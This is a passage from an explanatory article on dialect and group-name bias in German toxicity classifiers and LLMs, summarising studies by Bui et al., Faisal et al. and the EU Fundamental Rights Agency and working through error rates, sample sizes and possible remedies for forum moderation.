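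The texts were 350 passages from Wikipedia, 50 in each of seven varieties: Bavarian, Alemannic (which includes Swiss German), Rhine Franconian, Ripuarian, Low German, North Frisian and Saterland Frisian. GPT-4o translated each passage into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translation. The researchers then showed ten LLMs the original and the translation as the work of two writers, A and B. In another version of the test, they gave the models no passages and told them only that one person writes in dialect and the other in standard German.

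In the association task, the model assigned ten adjectives to the writers. The score for each trait is

bias = share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype + share of the other writer's adjectives that fit the opposite − 1

If four of the dialect writer's five adjectives mean "uneducated" and four of the other writer's five mean "educated", the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means the model follows the stereotype every time.

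In the decision task, the model wrote short profiles of the two writers and then decided, for example, which one to send to a job stall for psychiatrists and which to a stall for farmworkers. The score is the average of these choices, with a stereotypical one counted as 1 and the reverse as −1.

The ten models were two sizes each of Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Aya Expanse, the German model Leo-HessianAI, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. Testing each on six traits, with two ways of presenting the writers, gave 120 results per task. All but seven differed significantly from zero in the association task, and all but three in the decision task. Given only the passages, GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for "uneducated" in the association task and 0.91 in the decision task, where it made the stereotypical choice about 95% of the time.

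Bui and colleagues also report effect sizes as Cohen's d, the average score divided by how much the individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. For "uneducated" in the decision task with passages, effect sizes for the nine open models ranged from 0.15 for the smaller Aya to 1.15 for the larger Qwen. Within each family, the larger model was usually more biased.

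To test whether the models were just reacting to dialect as bad spelling, the researchers altered about half the words in the standard German passages, with typos or with missing, added or replaced words. Nearly all the biases were stronger for real dialect than for these garbled texts. In most cases, the models also reacted more strongly when the prompt only named the dialect. Both results suggest that the biases come from associations the models have learned about dialect speakers as a group.

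The size of the bias is debatable. The models had to choose between two writers, so even a slight preference could decide every case. When most of the models were also allowed to answer "none" or "both", the bias shrank but rarely disappeared. Zero is also a questionable baseline for "rural", because dialect speakers are more concentrated outside the cities, as the paper mentions. That explanation doesn't apply to "careless".

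### From stereotype to wrong flag

The study contains no toxicity task, so its results are not evidence that LLMs wrongly flag dialect comments as toxic. A moderation prompt normally contains one comment and a question about its content, with no second writer for comparison. A model could label the writer of "warum samma scheiße" a farmworker and still correctly classify the comment as harmless.

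The passages also differ from forum comments. One of the Bavarian texts, which begins "De Stratopause is da atmospherische Grenzschicht", explains where the stratosphere ends and contains nothing that anyone would flag in any dialect.

Two of the traits are close to toxicity. The models tended to describe dialect writers as temperamental, and in the association task they reversed the one favourable stereotype: nine of the 14 significant results for "friendly" linked dialect writers with being unfriendly. A model that associates a writer with bad temper may classify an ambiguous remark as an attack. These results are a good reason to run the toxicity test, but they can't replace it.

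Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, did run such a test, on 60 varieties in ten groups of languages, with three LLMs of at most 12 billion weights. German is not among them. Most of the texts were machine translations of English statements with toxicity ratings, or standard sentences that software had turned into dialect. The researchers measured

dialectal consistency = 1 − average difference in accuracy between the standard variety and its dialects

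Two of the models scored above 98% for consistency and the third 91.75%, with lows of 86% for Latvian and 87.5% for Finnish. However, the models agreed with the human ratings only about half the time, and a model can be very consistent across varieties while often being wrong in all of them.

Accuracy also hides the direction of the mistakes. Take 100 harmless and 100 toxic comments in each variety:

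| | Harmless, flagged | Toxic, missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14 | 45 | 70.5% |
| Dialect | 29 | 30 | 70.5% |

Consistency, the measure that Faisal and colleagues chose, is perfect even though a harmless dialect comment is twice as likely to be flagged. It therefore can't detect the unfairness that matters most to a forum's users.

The idea that dialect might raise toxicity scores comes from the United States, where researchers reported in 2019 that classifiers were more likely to flag posts in African American English. FRA found the same pattern in three English classifiers, which wrongly flagged 3.3% to 3.8% of the harmless posts least likely to be in African American English and 5.1% to 6.2% of those most likely to be. FRA adds that software can't reliably identify the dialect in short texts, and that the agency could run this test only in English because it lacked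 tools and data for other languages.

The American findings are only an analogy for German. Annotators and models can misread any variety they don't know, so the mechanism could be the same. But African American English is tied to race in a way that Bavarian is not, and the American figures don't show how large a German gap would be.

The German of migrant families and teenagers might be a closer parallel, particularly where friends use insults as greetings. Neither German study covers it, because the seven varieties in the study by Bui and colleagues are all regional and AustroTox doesn't record who wrote a comment. Results for Bavarian wouldn't carry over, because the vocabulary, spellings and prejudices are different.

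### Comments that name a group

FRA built its own classifiers because most commercial ones aren't open to inspection. The three German versions were a simple word-based model, a neural network that starts from ready-made word vectors, and a BERT model. FRA trained them on the GermEval tweets of 2018 and 2019 and about 27,000 tweets collected for a project on hate speech in journalism.

The researchers then wrote sentence templates, such as "Du bist ein kluger …" (you are a clever …), and inserted the names of different groups. About half the sentences were offensive. Because the rest of the sentence stayed the same, any difference in scores came from the group name.

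In German, the word "refugee" caused the most false alarms. The BERT model flagged almost every sentence containing it, including the friendly ones. On average, the three models also flagged at least a third of the harmless sentences about Muslims, foreigners and Roma. They hardly ever flagged sentences about Buddhists, queer people and Eritreans, so they missed more of the abuse against these groups.

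In its foreword, FRA warns that harmless phrases such as "I am Jewish" or "I am Muslim" may get flagged, but this happened in English and Italian, not German. The table shows each sentence's average score across the three models, with the highest single score in brackets. FRA used a threshold of about 50%.

| "I am …" | German (masculine form) | English |
|---|---|---|
| Buddhist | 18% (48%) | 11% (23%) |
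| Christian | 21% (48%) | 5% (9%) |
| Jewish | 18% (49%) | 33% (86%) |
| Muslim | 23% (49%) | 72% (94%) |

None of the German sentences crossed the threshold, but the longer ones showed large differences between groups. A forum that tested only "Ich bin Muslim" would have missed these differences.

German nouns also have feminine and masculine forms, which FRA tested separately. These are the false-positive rates:

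| German model | Feminine | Masculine |
|---|---|---|
| Word-based | 21% | 20% |
| Word vectors | 17% | 26% |
| BERT | 17% | 14% |

Whether comments about women fare better or worse depends on the model, so a forum can't rely on someone else's test.

The German averages need some caution. The model with word vectors was right on only 53% of the test sentences, barely better than chance, and its results changed considerably when FRA retrained it, so its figures are weak evidence of how a working classifier would behave. The BERT model was the most accurate of the three, at 68%, but it was also the one that flagged nearly everything about refugees.

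Among the words that raised the German scores most, FRA lists "widerlich" (disgusting), "hässlich" (ugly) and "Klemptner", a misspelling of "Klempner" (plumber). "Plumber" isn't an offensive word, so perhaps the misspelling raised scores because it was rare in the training data. If dialect spellings such as "gwusst" or "samma" had the same effect, people who write in dialect would get higher scores just for their spelling. One word is weak evidence, but the effect would be easy to test by adding deliberate misspellings to a few dozen harmless sentences.

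These models date from 2022 or earlier, and a strong LLM of late 2026 is unlikely to flag a comment about a clever refugee as toxic. But many forums would still use a small fine-tuned model to save money, and GELECTRA, one such model, had much the same fault in the HateCheck tests.

### How many comments a test needs

Suppose a forum collects 100 harmless comments in dialect and its classifier flags 14 of them. The margin of error, for a range that would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 such tests, is

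1.96 × √(0.14 × 0.86 ÷ 100) = 0.068

The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 7% to 21%. If the rate for standard German is 14%, the forum's operators have learned almost nothing about whether dialect writers are worse off, because those writers could be wrongly flagged anywhere from half as often to 50% more often.

To find a real difference between two rates p₁ and p₂ in four out of five tests, with a 5% risk of seeing one that isn't there, the forum needs about this many harmless comments in each group:

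n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

| Standard German | Dialect | Comments per group |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 28% | 130 |
| 14% | 20% | 610 |
| 14% | 17% | 2,280 |

A doubling of the false-positive rate for dialect comments is easy to detect. Detecting a rise from 14% to 20%, which regular commenters would notice, takes about 610 harmless comments per group. If one comment in 20 is in dialect and 95% of those are harmless, someone has to read nearly 13,000 comments to find that many harmless dialect comments, which takes about 64 hours at 18 seconds each. Differences in the false-negative rate are even harder to detect because toxic dialect comments are much rarer.

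A paired test needs a smaller sample. A dialect speaker rewrites each harmless comment in standard German, and the forum counts how often the flag changes. If 7% of comments are flagged only in dialect and 1% only in standard German, the gap is again six points, but about 170 pairs are enough to detect it because topic and opinion are the same in both versions. The rewrite has to keep the tone of the original, however. A translator who replaces a coarse dialect word with a polite standard one creates a difference that has nothing to do with dialect. Critics could raise the same objection to the translation test of Perspective. The paired test also can't show whether dialect writers are flagged because they discuss different subjects.

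### What a forum can do about it

The most direct remedy is to train the classifier on more examples of the kind it gets wrong. This works for group names, where adding examples from GAHD largely stopped GELECTRA from flagging neutral mentions. For dialect, a forum would need harmless and abusive comments in the same variety, labelled by people who speak it. The labelling would mainly take up these speakers' time, but a one-sided batch of harmless examples could also make the model miss threats.

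Hiding the group names from the classifier is quicker. If the software replaces "Muslime", "Flüchtlinge" and "Autofahrer" (drivers) with the same placeholder, the name can no longer raise the score. But then the classifier can't distinguish a demand to ban cars from a demand to ban a religion. FRA raises a related problem with making data neutral. If some groups really do suffer more abuse, a model that doesn't account for this may miss more of it. Hostile users can also avoid the names altogether, like the people FRA mentions who write "Juice" for "Jews".

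For comments that swear without offending anyone, Pachinger and colleagues suggest having a small fine-tuned model mark the vulgar words and an LLM then classify the marked comment. They didn't test this. The marks might help when the LLM doesn't recognize an Austrian word, or they might just make it give more weight to the swearing.

A forum could also set a higher threshold for dialect comments. In the invented forum at the start of this section, suppose this reduces the number of wrongly flagged comments from 60 to 20 of the 200 acceptable dialect comments, but increases the number of missed comments from five to nine of the 20 toxic ones. Both error rates then equal those for standard German, so the forum satisfies equalised odds. Many forums would think it worth missing four more toxic comments to avoid wrongly flagging 40 acceptable ones.

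The software has to recognise dialect first, which is difficult because many comments are short or mix dialect with standard German. Users who noticed that dialect comments were treated differently could write their insults in dialect. If the groups are religious or ethnic rather than regional, a forum would have to record sensitive facts about its users. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) thinks this can be justified for detecting bias, but only if it is strictly necessary and there are safeguards.

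Human review limits the damage from whatever bias remains. FRA accepts that flagging nearly every text with the word "Muslim" may be tolerable if well-trained people check all posts in detail before anyone acts. But if moderators check only the flagged comments, those about Muslims appear later than the rest, and in a fast discussion a two-hour delay effectively excludes a comment. Reviewers also need to understand the language used in the comments, because a moderator who doesn't know the word "samma" can't correct a classifier's errors on comments that contain it.
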